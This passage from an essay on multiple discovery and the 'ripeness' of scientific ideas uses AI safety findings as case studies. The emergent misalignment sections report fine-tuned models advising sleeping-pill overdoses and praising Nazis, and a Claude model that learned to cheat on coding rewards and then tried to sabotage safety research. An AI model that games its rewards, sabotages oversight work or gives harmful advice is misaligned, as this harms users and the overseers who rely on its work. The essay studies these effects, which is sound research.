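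The model also clearly misfits the last row, where it gives four cases and Merton has 17. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in four datasets: Merton's list, Simonton's 1,434 multiples, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 groups of papers that they identified from citations. They used a loose test to decide which papers in the last dataset made the same discovery. It groups highly cited papers that displaced the same earlier work, so it treats Alonzo Church and Alan Turing as having made one discovery because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results. But the tail also appears in the datasets that other people compiled.

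We would expect a long tail if some discoveries are much more likely than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have a μ of 0.1 and the other half have a μ of 1.9, so that the average is still 1. People would miss 90% of the first half and only 15% of the second. About 22 possible discoveries per 1,000 would have five or more discoverers, compared with about four per 1,000 if every discovery had a μ of 1. An average can therefore hide a group of nearly inevitable discoveries among many unlikely ones, and a list of multiples will mostly contain the likely ones.

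The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner raised a different objection in 1983. Unlike Price's blindfolded apple pickers, scientists hear about each other's results and stop looking. Brannigan and Wanner therefore proposed a model in which each discovery makes a repeat discovery less likely. Simonton replied in 1986 that such communication makes large multiples rarer, while differences between discoveries make them more common, so a simple Poisson distribution might fit fairly well partly because the errors from ignoring these two effects cancel.

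The model can also be applied to ordinary science. For 2.9% of solved proteins to have several discoverers, μ must be about 0.06. That is far below Price's value of 1, partly because Hill and Stein counted races between teams working at around the same time, while Merton's list has no such limit. With μ this small, any particular protein is unlikely to have a second discoverer, but about 29 of every 1,000 solved proteins would still have one, even if every protein had the same chance of it.

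### What happened when communication stopped

Wars and closed borders have occasionally cut scientists off from each other's publications for years, which gives them a chance to rediscover things.

Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied the First World War, during which journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. Scientists' citations of recent work from the other side fell by 85%. To see whether the two sides still worked on the same things, the researchers translated the titles of papers into English and measured how similar each was to the five closest titles from different groups of countries. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from Germany and its allies as to its closest American ones. During the war, the two sides' papers grew steadily less similar. They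 stopped diverging when journals began to circulate again, but didn't fully converge.

If the state of knowledge alone determined what came next, separated scientists should have continued in parallel for some time. This evidence suggests they didn't, although titles show only what people worked on, not what they found. The war also changed what governments wanted from scientists, so isolation may not be the only reason for the divergence.

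The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) describe how Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s, and how his student Vladimir Arnold founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might be able to help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

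These examples have the same weakness as the lists of multiples, since people remember the results that one side lacked. At a rediscovery rate of 2–3% a year, the Americans should have been missing most of what the Soviets had found, but Clancy isn't sure that they were. The arrival of Soviet mathematics disrupted the American job market for mathematicians, but had no obvious effect on the number of papers or on how often people cited them. The Americans may have already learned of the most important results, or found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that hadn't reached the West and checking how many had an American equivalent.

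Some specific results did turn up on both sides. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives the example of Cook's theorem, which shows that a quick method for the satisfiability problem would give a quick method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in the Soviet Union in 1973. Whitty also discusses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Seki Takakazu in Japan both found it around 1700, apparently with no contact between their mathematical traditions. Historians whom Whitty quotes find this especially striking because the sequence is so specific and didn't follow from any general trend. Separation makes duplication rarer, then, but duplication doesn't require a shared culture.

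### Biases in the counts

Selective reporting can make multiples look more common than they are. People often recount how Bell and Gray reached the patent office on the same day, but they rarely mention that an inventor had no rival. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of rediscovered results in statistics and physics, reports that "almost everything appears to be re-discovered twice". For example, George Udny Yule described a growth process in 1925 that others published again in 1949 and 1999. This is good evidence that scientists can reinvent a result decades after it appeared in another field's journals. But the survey can't show how often results are rediscovered, because it covers only those that were.

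Automatic searches have a different problem, which is that they can count pairs of papers that aren't independent discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in nearly the same way. They found 18,417 candidate pairs and checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries, 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over two papers, and 16 were neither. Counting all 80 as independent discoveries would make duplication look more than twice as common as it was.

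Other errors hide multiples. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Kim and colleagues show that mutual citations badly distort the standard index of how disruptive a paper is. One of the two papers would have ranked in the top 1% without the mutual citation, which put it at the very bottom. Li and colleagues selected their papers with that index, so they will have missed some multiples whose discoverers cited each other.

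Losing a race also makes a paper harder to find. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hill and Stein report that scooped teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals, so people who start from famous papers will tend to find the winner and miss the loser. Few teams give up on publishing if they are scooped after finishing the work. In the 2020 version, Hill and Stein report that being scooped reduced the chance of publishing by 2.5%. But a team that hears about a rival earlier can abandon the project before it has anything to submit, leaving no record in any database.

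Groups may also merge, as Ragavan did with Ananth and Sahai, and as Koch did with Langosco. In a count of papers, both cases could look like singletons.

Nobody has made even a rough count of AI-risk framings, including those with a single discoverer. Suppose researchers published 200 framings and other groups duplicated 3% of them, the ordinary rate for scientific papers. That would produce six multiples even if no framing was riper than the rest. If there were only 30 framings, the same rate would produce about one, and three or four clear cases would be hard to explain by chance. Someone could find out which number is closer by listing every framing in a few years' worth of papers and forum posts before looking for matches.

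## What makes a framing ripe, and how far duplication proves it

If someone made that list and found more duplicated framings than chance would produce, ripeness would be the natural explanation. Testing that explanation requires defining ripeness in a way that can be measured.

### Ripeness as a rate

We can define a framing's ripeness as the rate at which people would find it, given present knowledge, tools and people. More exactly, it is the average number of groups that would independently reach the framing in a year if none of them heard of the others' success. If this rate is λ and stays constant, the chance that at least one group gets there within t years is

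1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of 2 a year, a framing has an 86% chance of appearing in the first year, and half of all such framings would appear within about four months. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance in the first year is 10%, and it would take almost seven years for half of them to appear.

Inevitability differs from ripeness because it concerns whether people will ever find a framing. A framing with a discovery rate of 0.1 a year isn't ripe, but it has a 99% chance of being found within 50 years, which makes it nearly inevitable. A ripe framing could also fail to appear, for instance if the field lost its funding next month.

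Fashion is easy to confuse with ripeness. The rate of discovery is roughly the number of people looking multiplied by each person's yearly chance of success. A hundred people with a 2% chance each give a rate of 2 a year, and so do ten people with a 20% chance. Fashion affects only the number of people. It can make a framing ripe, but only while people keep looking, and if everyone's chance is close to zero, even a large crowd won't find anything.

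The rate also depends on how much one counts as a single discovery. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent considered what would have happened if James Watson and Francis Crick had not worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. He thought that one person would have seen that the molecule is a double helix, another would have recognized the bonds between the strands, and others would have added the rest over months or years. On this view, the parts were riper for discovery than the whole. Merton called Stent's views on uniqueness the first really novel contribution to the subject that he had heard in 35 years, according to *History of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology* (1970), a report on a conference where Stent presented them.

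Researchers developed the idea of goal misgeneralization in parts. Mikulik drew the main distinction in 2019, Koch and Langosco's team demonstrated the failure in 2021, and Shah's team published a more general definition in 2022.

### Discoveries that came too early or too late

Stent was mainly interested in discoveries that nobody could use at the time. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues transferred a trait from one strain of bacteria to another using purified DNA, which showed that genes consist of DNA. Geneticists discussed the result but, in Stent's account, could do little with it for eight years. In 1950, only one of the 20 geneticists who wrote essays for the field's fiftieth anniversary gave the result more than a passing mention.

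Stent's explanation is that biologists thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, like starch, that repeated the same four units in a regular order and so couldn't carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units differ between organisms. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase produced new evidence for DNA's genetic role, which had an immediate impact.

Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He also thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims, according to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a UC Press book on this idea.

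A finding is premature if people can't yet use it, whereas ripeness is about whether they will make it. A premature finding can still be discovered more than once. In 1914–1916, Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. The leading authorities dismissed it, and others rediscovered it in the 1950s. The rediscovery is some evidence that the theory was ripe by then, but little evidence about whether it was ripe in 1914.

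The geneticist Joshua Lederberg disputed Stent's main example in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, which Scientific American did not publish. His own career is a partial counterexample. According to *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986), he read Avery's paper promptly. It sharpened his interest in whether bacteria exchange genes, and by July 1945 he had a detailed plan for finding out.

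Wei Dai's 2003 message about evolution and AI also had little effect at first, but it doesn't clearly meet Stent's criterion, because anyone who knew about birth control could follow the steps. Zuckerman and Lederberg use "premature" more broadly, to include discoveries neglected because they appeared in an obscure place, and a mailing list seems to qualify.

Zuckerman and Lederberg also described the opposite case, the "postmature" discovery. A discovery is postmature if, in retrospect, scientists at an earlier time had the techniques to make it and could have understood it and appreciated its implications. The example is Lederberg's discovery, with Edward Tatum, that bacteria can recombine their genes. They observed this in May 1946, about two months after Lederberg arrived at Tatum's laboratory. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the experiment had been technically feasible by 1908, when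 another researcher used drug resistance as a marker in similar work on a different organism and got a negative result.

They blame the 38-year delay partly on a label. In 1875 Ferdinand Cohn had classified bacteria as "fission fungi", which implied that they reproduce only by splitting. Bacteriologists dismissed reports of variation as contamination. Most of them studied disease, and geneticists preferred larger organisms, so neither group pursued the question of whether bacteria could reproduce in other ways.

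One of the two people who judged this discovery overdue had made it himself, and "feasible" overstates how easy it would have been. With the 1946 techniques, only about 5% of strains of *E. coli*, the species used, show recombination. Someone picking strains at random would have had to try 14 for an even chance of success. A discovery can therefore be possible for decades without being ripe. In 1908 the rate was low because hardly anyone was looking and those who looked would probably have failed.

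An existing framing can hide a new one, as Cohn's label did. The label "poor generalization" covered both loss of skill and pursuit of the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues note that earlier research on how systems perform in new situations had largely failed to separate the two.

### What goal misgeneralization had to wait for

If ripeness depends on tools, the date a tool appeared should help explain the date of the finding. For goal misgeneralization, the obvious tool is Procgen, the suite of games that Koch and Langosco's team adapted. OpenAI announced it in *Procgen Benchmark* on December 3, 2019, 17 months before the first demonstration.

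Procgen made such experiments quick to run. Its 16 games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core. OpenAI trained its agents for 200 million steps, which would be about 11 hours of play at 5,000 steps per second. The easy versions of the games need roughly an eighth of the resources.

Procgen also met a need. If an agent loses its skills in new surroundings, the experiment shows only that the agent is incompetent there. OpenAI found that agents had to train on 500 to 1,000 different levels before they could cope with new ones, so an experiment with video games needed a tool like Procgen, which can generate as many levels as a researcher wants.

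But the experiment didn't have to use video games. In November 2017, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau had introduced nine small grid worlds for testing whether AI systems behave safely. Each has a reward that the agent maximizes and a separate measure of whether it does what the designers want. Shah and colleagues' example of the tree-chopping agent also takes place on a grid. It is simple enough that *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) tries to rebuild it from the paper's description, partly as practice in writing such environments. So the failure could have been demonstrated without Procgen, though Procgen made the demonstration more convincing.

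The idea for the experiment came before Procgen. Hubinger and Barnett posted their proposals in the autumn of 2019. Shah discussed them in his Alignment Newsletter and wrote that he had developed his own proposal "along the same lines". Like Hubinger, he wanted to look for systems that keep their skills but not their goal, but he preferred a more complex setting, such as Minecraft. He did not plan to carry out his proposal soon and invited others to do so.

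Several people proposed roughly the same experiment: Hubinger and Shah by late 2019, and then Koch and Langosco, apparently independently of each other. All of these proposals came after *Risks from Learned Optimization* was published in June 2019, so the proposal seems to have been ripe once that paper existed. Carrying it out took another year and a half, seemingly because too few people had time to do it. AI Safety Camp supplied a team, and one of its members, Lee Sharkey, suggested using Procgen.

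### What overoptimization had to wait for

Researchers could not observe overoptimization in a language model until they had one trained on people's preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, described such a model in September 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues reported the effect 12 months later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's derivation needed no AI system, and a mathematician could have done it decades earlier, so it may be a postmature discovery. If it is, there is no recent tool from which to measure a lag.

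The main obstacle to measuring the whole curve was the cost of human judgments. Gao and colleagues point out that the differences in quality are small. Suppose people's approval falls from 52% to 50% between two points on the curve. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs about 5,000 comparisons at each point. A curve with 20 points then takes 100,000 judgments, and Gao and colleagues measured many curves. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Ziegler and colleagues had used 60,000 judgments to train a summarizer.

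Gao and colleagues' solution was to have a "gold" model stand in for the human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* credits them with introducing this way of studying the problem. But an important part of it, the simulated judge, was already three years old. Ziegler and colleagues had used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in that role to find out how many human answers their method would need. Gao and colleagues' new use for a simulated judge was to track how far a proxy departs from the judgments it learned from.

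The overoptimization paper's gold model came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had described seven months earlier, in March 2022. Cheap labels were not necessary in principle, since a company could have measured the same kind of curve by paying for enough human judgments, but nobody had done so.

### Emergent misalignment, and what the lags add up to

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, after training chat models to write insecure code. Their discovery depended on access to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on one's own examples. OpenAI began offering this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and for the stronger GPT-4o in August 2024.

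The finding is about what fine-tuning does, so discovering it required some way to fine-tune a model. OpenAI's service was not necessary, because anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune chat models with public weights. But Betley's team found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, so access to a strong model probably made the effect much easier to notice.

| Finding | Enabling condition | Lag | Was the condition necessary? |
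|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization demonstrated, May 2021 | Safety grid worlds, November 2017 | 42 months | No, a researcher could build one |
| The same | Procgen, December 2019 | 17 months | No, but it made a convincing test cheap |
| Overoptimization observed in a language model, September 2020 | Preference-trained language model, September 2019 | 12 months | Yes |
| Overoptimization curve measured, October 2022 | Simulated judge, September 2019 | 37 months | No, but human judges cost too much |
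| The same | InstructGPT's reward model, March 2022 | 7 months | No, but it was ready to use |
| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023 | 18 months | No, public models were an alternative |
| The same | Fine-tuning of GPT-4o, August 2024 | 6 months | No, but it made the effect easier to see |

Most of the conditions in the table made the work cheaper or easier. The lags also depend heavily on which condition one picks, so one could choose 17, 7 and 6 months to argue that findings quickly follow their tools, or 42, 37 and 18 months to argue the opposite.

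### More researchers, or better tools?

A growing field will make more discoveries each year even without new tools, and if the number of people grows faster than the number of questions, it will make more duplicate discoveries too. *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* plots Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries to check an impression that many people in machine learning were arriving at very similar ideas. The number of multiple discoveries rose with population and showed no distinct periods, a result the study calls inconclusive.

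The number of researchers grows gradually. If it rose by 30% a year, the discovery rate would rise by about 45% over the 17 months between Procgen and the first demonstration. A new tool can have a much larger effect, because it can make previously impossible work doable in an afternoon. Growth in the number of researchers therefore poorly explains a finding that comes soon after a particular product, as emergent misalignment did. But emergent misalignment is only one case, and interest in the safety of language models was also growing quickly at the time.

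The availability of researchers explains the timing of the goal misgeneralization work at least as well as the availability of tools does. Proposals and usable grid worlds both existed by late 2019, but the experiment happened only after a team formed to do it. For the overoptimization curve, the price of labels seems to matter more than the number of researchers.

The two explanations also overlap, since accessible tools attract researchers. OpenAI included the easy versions of the Procgen games for researchers with little computing power. Counting discoveries per researcher before and after a tool appears could separate the explanations. If only the number of researchers mattered, the rate per researcher would stay the same.

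### How much a second discoverer is worth

We can now work out how strongly a duplicate supports ripeness. All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose a ripe framing has an average of 2 independent discoverers a year and an unripe one has 0.1, and that the numbers follow the Poisson distribution that Price used. We look only at framings that somebody found during the year, since nobody can list the others. The chance that such a framing has more than one discoverer is

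1 − λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ))

The chance of duplication is 69% for a ripe framing and 5% for an unripe one. Duplication is therefore about 14 times more probable if the framing is ripe than if it isn't (the likelihood ratio). Someone who began with even odds should end up 93% confident that a duplicated framing was ripe.

Starting with even odds that a found framing is ripe assumes that there were about nine unripe possibilities for every ripe one, because ripe framings are about nine times as likely to be found within the year. If there were 90 unripe possibilities for every ripe one, the odds that a found framing is ripe would start at about 1 to 10, and a duplicate would raise confidence that it is ripe to only about 58%.

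The calculation also assumes that the second discoverer is independent. Often the idea will have leaked through a conversation, a draft or a shared adviser, but the second paper will still look like a separate discovery. Leakage adds false duplicates mainly to unripe framings, because most of those have a single discoverer. The table shows the effect of adding an apparent second discoverer to some share of the framings that would have had only one.

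| Share of single discoveries that gain a false second | Duplicated, if ripe | Duplicated, if unripe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 5% | 14 | 93% |
| 5% | 70% | 10% | 7.3 | 88% |
| 10% | 72% | 14% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 25% | 77% | 29% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 50% | 84% | 52% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 1.07 | 52% |

If one in 20 single discoveries leaks, the likelihood ratio falls by roughly half. If half of them leak, a duplicate is barely evidence of ripeness. AI safety is a small field in which people advise on each other's projects and read each other's drafts, so a leak rate of 5% seems optimistic.

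A shared AI model can have the same effect as a leak, at least when the question is whether people who think differently would also reach the idea. If two groups ask the same model the same question, the second will often get the same answer as the first, so the 90% row may be close to the truth.

For a specific pair of papers, the documents are more informative than an average leakage rate. Because Shah advised the first goal misgeneralization team, the DeepMind paper adds almost nothing to the case for ripeness. The 2019 proposals by Hubinger and Shah are better evidence, although they came from the same small community and drew on the same earlier text.

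In the example without leakage, 31% of ripe framings and 95% of unripe ones have a single discoverer, so finding no second discoverer should lower confidence that a framing is ripe from 50% to 25%. But as Merton pointed out, publication gives rivals a reason to stop. If it prevented three-quarters of the duplicates that would otherwise have appeared, for ripe and unripe framings alike, finding only one discoverer would lower confidence only to about 46%. The likelihood ratio for a duplicate that does appear would still be 14.

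### Is the argument circular?

Someone could object that ripeness explains nothing if the only sign of it is that two groups found the same framing. Saying they found it because it was ripe would then just repeat that they both found it.

Stent faced the same objection at the 1970 conference. According to the report, some people there dismissed prematurity as essentially a tautology, since the evidence that a discovery was premature seemed to be that nobody appreciated it. Stent replied that he had defined prematurity without reference to appreciation. Someone who doesn't know how geneticists reacted to Avery's result can still ask whether simple logical steps led from it to what chemists believed about DNA in 1944.

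The same reply works for ripeness, because enabling conditions can be dated independently of the framings they make possible. Procgen, for example, came out on December 3, 2019, and that date doesn't depend on what anyone later found with it. We can therefore test whether ripeness is real by checking whether framings tend to appear soon after their conditions are in place, and whether the ones that appear quickly have more duplicates.

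The lags in the three AI cases are still a weak test of ripeness. If we use the invented rates from the example and assume that the search began when the condition arrived, the likelihood of a lag of t years is proportional to λe^(−λt). A 6-month lag is then about 8 times as likely for a ripe framing as for an unripe one, but a 17-month lag, as with Procgen, is only 1.4 times as likely. For the overoptimization curve, a 7-month lag favours ripeness by nearly 7 to 1, while a 37-month lag counts against it by more than 17 to 1. Which lag applies depends on whether the missing condition was a good reward model or the idea of a simulated judge.

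If people choose the condition after they know when the finding appeared, they can always pick one that gives a short lag, which makes the argument circular again. To avoid this, one group of researchers could list and date the conditions for many framings without knowing who found them or how often, while another group counted the independent discoverers. The list would also have to include tools that led to no new framing, or every tool would appear to have been followed by a discovery.

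Even with a careful list, some judgments would have to wait until afterwards. Zuckerman and Lederberg thought that people can recognize premature and postmature discoveries only in retrospect. Stent disagreed about premature ones, and in 1972 he gave a current example, the claim that injecting an untrained animal with tissue extract from a trained one could transfer a memory. Few neurophysiologists had bothered to check it, and Stent argued that they had no reason to, because nothing known about the brain could explain such a result. His criterion could identify a claim that the field wasn't ready to use, but only after somebody had made it.

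## Whether a ripe framing can be foreseen: emergent misalignment

According to the fifth step of the argument, a competent person could state a ripe framing before anyone finds it. Stent's criterion isn't enough to establish this, because a high rate of discovery doesn't guarantee foresight. Many people may be likely to stumble on something that none of them has in mind.

Someone might foresee any of four things about a future finding:

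- that some new failure will turn up
- which failure it will be
- when someone will find it
- how the discoverers will describe it

In 2024, people could safely predict that researchers would soon report some new way for training to go wrong, but that was too vague to test. If they had known which failure was coming, they could have designed an experiment to look for it, even without knowing when it would be reported. How a failure is described matters because researchers use the description to decide what to check next. If a model starts giving vicious answers after extra training, a researcher who thinks the training broke the model will test its general abilities, while one who thinks the training changed its character will ask it about its values.

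Emergent misalignment is a good test case because its discoverers asked other researchers for their expectations before publishing.

### An accident with insecure code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues were originally studying whether a language model that has learned a habit from examples can describe that habit. Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, told the story to the podcast host Daniel Filan in June 2025. The team wanted another habit to test, and Evans suggested a dataset from an older Anthropic paper. In it, a user who seems to be a novice asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

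The model trained on this data could report that it sometimes wrote insecure code. When the team asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave a much lower score than the original model did. To test whether it really was misaligned, Betley asked it questions unrelated to code. When he asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. It sometimes advised bored users to take a large dose of sleeping pills. Evans at first thought the training might simply have broken the model. No theory had led the team to look for the effect.

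For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked out, and about 6% of the time on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers in thousands of tries.

The team then changed the data to find the cause. When the assistant answered the same kind of request with secure code, the misalignment almost vanished. It also mostly vanished when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it, for example to show a computer security class. So the effect seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who hasn't asked for anything harmful.

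Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could "jailbreak" a model, meaning make it comply with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment was different, because the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, and a jailbroken model rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions.

Evans's intuition about why emergent misalignment happens is that a malicious assistant is more likely to write sabotaged code than a helpful one, so training that makes such code more probable also makes the assistant somewhat more malicious. The model could in principle learn to be malicious only about Python, but that would be a strange character with few precedents in the text that models learn from. Nothing in the fine-tuning data counteracts the broader change. This argument would have suggested the right experiment if someone had made it in 2024, but as far as Evans knows, nobody did.

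### What other researchers expected

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview, Evans says he isn't aware of any theoretical model or conceptual argument that predicted this kind of generalization. He also mentions "a little survey" in which people did not expect the result.

His announcement of the paper, which *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes, describes the survey. Before releasing the paper, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

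This was easier than real foresight, because the respondents only had to find a listed result plausible, while a forecaster would have had to think of it. If they couldn't do that, they probably couldn't have predicted the result without being shown it.

The survey is still weak evidence. Evans gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings in either account. A rating of surprise is also hard to convert into a probability. People might call a result surprising whether they had given it a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance, but a 20% chance of finding a serious failure would be an excellent reason to run a cheap experiment. The respondents' surprise at the real results also means less if they found most of the other items surprising. And even if they were surprised on average, one or two of them may have expected the effect.

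In the same month, February 2025, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart reported a related effect in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*. Together with the short gap after OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, this suggests that the finding was ripe by then. If so, it is a counterexample to the fifth step, because the researchers in the survey didn't foresee a finding that was about to be made.

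### The follow-up studies

Other groups soon found the effect in many more settings. In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that it was considerably stronger in GPT-4.1. It also appeared in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In June, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got higher rates of misalignment than the insecure code had produced.

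OpenAI also produced the effect in reasoning models. According to Evans's interview with 80,000 Hours, before misbehaving, one of them sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". The researchers also found features inside the network that they associated with bad personas. This fits Evans's idea that the training changes the assistant's character.

Anthropic's study was more realistic, because nobody wrote malicious examples for the model to copy. The company trained a Claude model on programming tasks, using something close to its normal reinforcement learning. Some of the tasks had a loophole that let the model score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed unrelated bad behaviours. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. Evans adds that Anthropic later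 found some misalignment in models it had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, for internal testing. The company had been using these models without knowing about the misalignment.

People found these later results easier to predict. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post responding to the original paper, reports that Claude 3.7 gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model. Evans's April talk confirmed that it did. The same post quotes the commentator Janus, who expected stronger models to show a stronger effect. GPT-4.1 and the weaker models that the original team trained on insecure code fit that prediction. But other datasets have since produced clear misalignment in small models, so the pattern also depends on the data.

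The post calls Claude's forecast its most interesting one, so there were others, and they may have done worse. Even so, a model made a specific and correct forecast about emergent misalignment soon after the idea became public. But researchers who saw the original result on a list shortly before it became public had found it highly surprising.

### Measuring the effect

Scoring a forecast requires a way to tell whether it came true, and researchers disagree about how to measure emergent misalignment. They usually ask the fine-tuned model a set of questions and have another language model, the judge, score the answers.

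*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a student project that fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including customer support, finance and fiction. The standard judge found misalignment, but many of the answers seemed odd rather than malicious when the students read them. A model trained on stories sometimes replied to serious questions with fiction, and one trained on database queries replied with a query. Another said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

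The students distinguish three levels of generalization. A model trained on risky financial advice may give such advice when someone asks about money. It may bring finance into its answer to an open question such as "What is your wish?" Or it may express hostility to humans on all sorts of topics. The students would call only this last kind emergent misalignment. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to count only that kind, the rates fell.

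Betley replied that he had checked the original judge's decisions by hand for GPT-4o, and that the judge's instructions already excluded answers consisting of irrelevant code. He thinks the errors matter less for showing that the effect exists than for comparing its strength between models. If the true rate is 5% and the judge's figure is 15%, the effect is still there, but one model might score higher than another only because its answers go off topic more often.

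*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) argues more broadly that the evaluation method has changed little since the first paper. Results still depend on the choice of judge and the score threshold for misalignment, and two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in entirely different ways. A forecast that some dataset "will cause emergent misalignment" could therefore be right according to one judge and wrong according to another, unless the forecaster specifies the questions, judge and threshold beforehand.

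### Two experiments that people described in advance

The experiments that Hubinger and Barnett proposed in 2019, before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization, are better examples of foresight.

Hubinger imagined training an agent to reach the end of small mazes in which a green arrow always marked the end, then putting it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might be unable to navigate the larger maze, it might go to the end as intended, or it might navigate skilfully to the arrow. He found the last possibility the most worrying because the agent would be competently pursuing the wrong objective.

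This was a list of possible outcomes, not a forecast. Rohin Shah went a little further in the discussion. He thought that if only the arrow moved, the agent would more likely than not keep its ability to solve mazes, whether or not it kept the intended goal. If the maze also got larger, he thought the agent would more likely than not fail completely.

Hubinger's maze rewarded the agent for reaching a place, and an object was the misleading proxy. The later maze experiment swapped these roles. It rewarded the agent for reaching the cheese, and the agent ignored the cheese and went to the usual corner. This was the kind of failure that worried Hubinger, but someone who had read the post as predicting that agents chase conspicuous objects would have predicted the wrong result.

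Barnett's proposal was more specific, and Koch and Langosco's team later built a game very close to it. He expected that an agent trained to open chests while keys were scarce could start pursuing keys for their own sake, and would then collect too many once keys were plentiful. The discussion under his post produced a stricter test. It involved writing one program that collects keys as efficiently as possible and another that opens chests as efficiently as possible, then seeing which the trained agent resembles.

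The team's agent did collect surplus keys. It also kept opening chests, so it did not only collect keys, but Barnett had already described the environment, the change to make and the direction of the error.

| Finding | Did anyone say which failure? | Did anyone say when? | Did the description already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collects surplus keys (2021) | Yes, Barnett | No | Yes |
| Agent solves mazes but seeks the wrong target (2021) | Hubinger, as one of three possibilities | No | Yes |
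| Insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned (2025) | Nobody that Evans knows of | No | No |
| The same effect in base models (2025) | Yes, Claude 3.7, at 85% | No | Yes |

Barnett and Hubinger used the framing from *Risks from Learned Optimization* to work out where a failure should appear, much as Gao and colleagues used an equation fitted to small samples to predict the results for larger ones. Their success suggests that people can foresee new instances of a framing they already have, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have foreseen the framing itself. That would require a text that described the idea before it was first stated, which is close to a contradiction because the text would itself be the first statement.

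A person could still foresee a framing in a looser sense, by naming the area where it will appear or the observation that will prompt it. For example, someone in 2024 might have written that fine-tuning a model on one bad habit could affect its unrelated behaviour, and that people should test for this. That suggestion would have been enough for researchers to find the effect on purpose.

### Reading predictions back into old texts

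Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. When the emergent misalignment paper came out, some readers replied that the result was obvious, and Evans answered one of them by citing the survey. *On Emergent Misalignment* says most of these readers were misremembering what they used to think. The writer Colin Fraser said he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. According to the post, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This prediction was correct, but almost any side effect would have confirmed it.

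Historians can make a similar mistake with documents. Merton used the word "adumbrationism" for the habit of finding a new idea in old texts that don't really contain it. A reader who knows the new idea fills in what the old text leaves out, so a vague remark looks like a precursor.

The "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's games, is an older idea that training a model to have a good quality makes the opposite quality easier to bring out. Several people brought it up when they saw the insecure-code results, and the resemblance is obvious. But if the misbehaviour were an inversion of the model's training as a well-behaved assistant, a base model without that training shouldn't show it. Evans reported that base models did show it, and were more misaligned than the assistant models when the team tested both in the same way. Someone who had taken the older idea seriously might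 have thought of fine-tuning on bad behaviour, but would have been wrong about an important part of the result.

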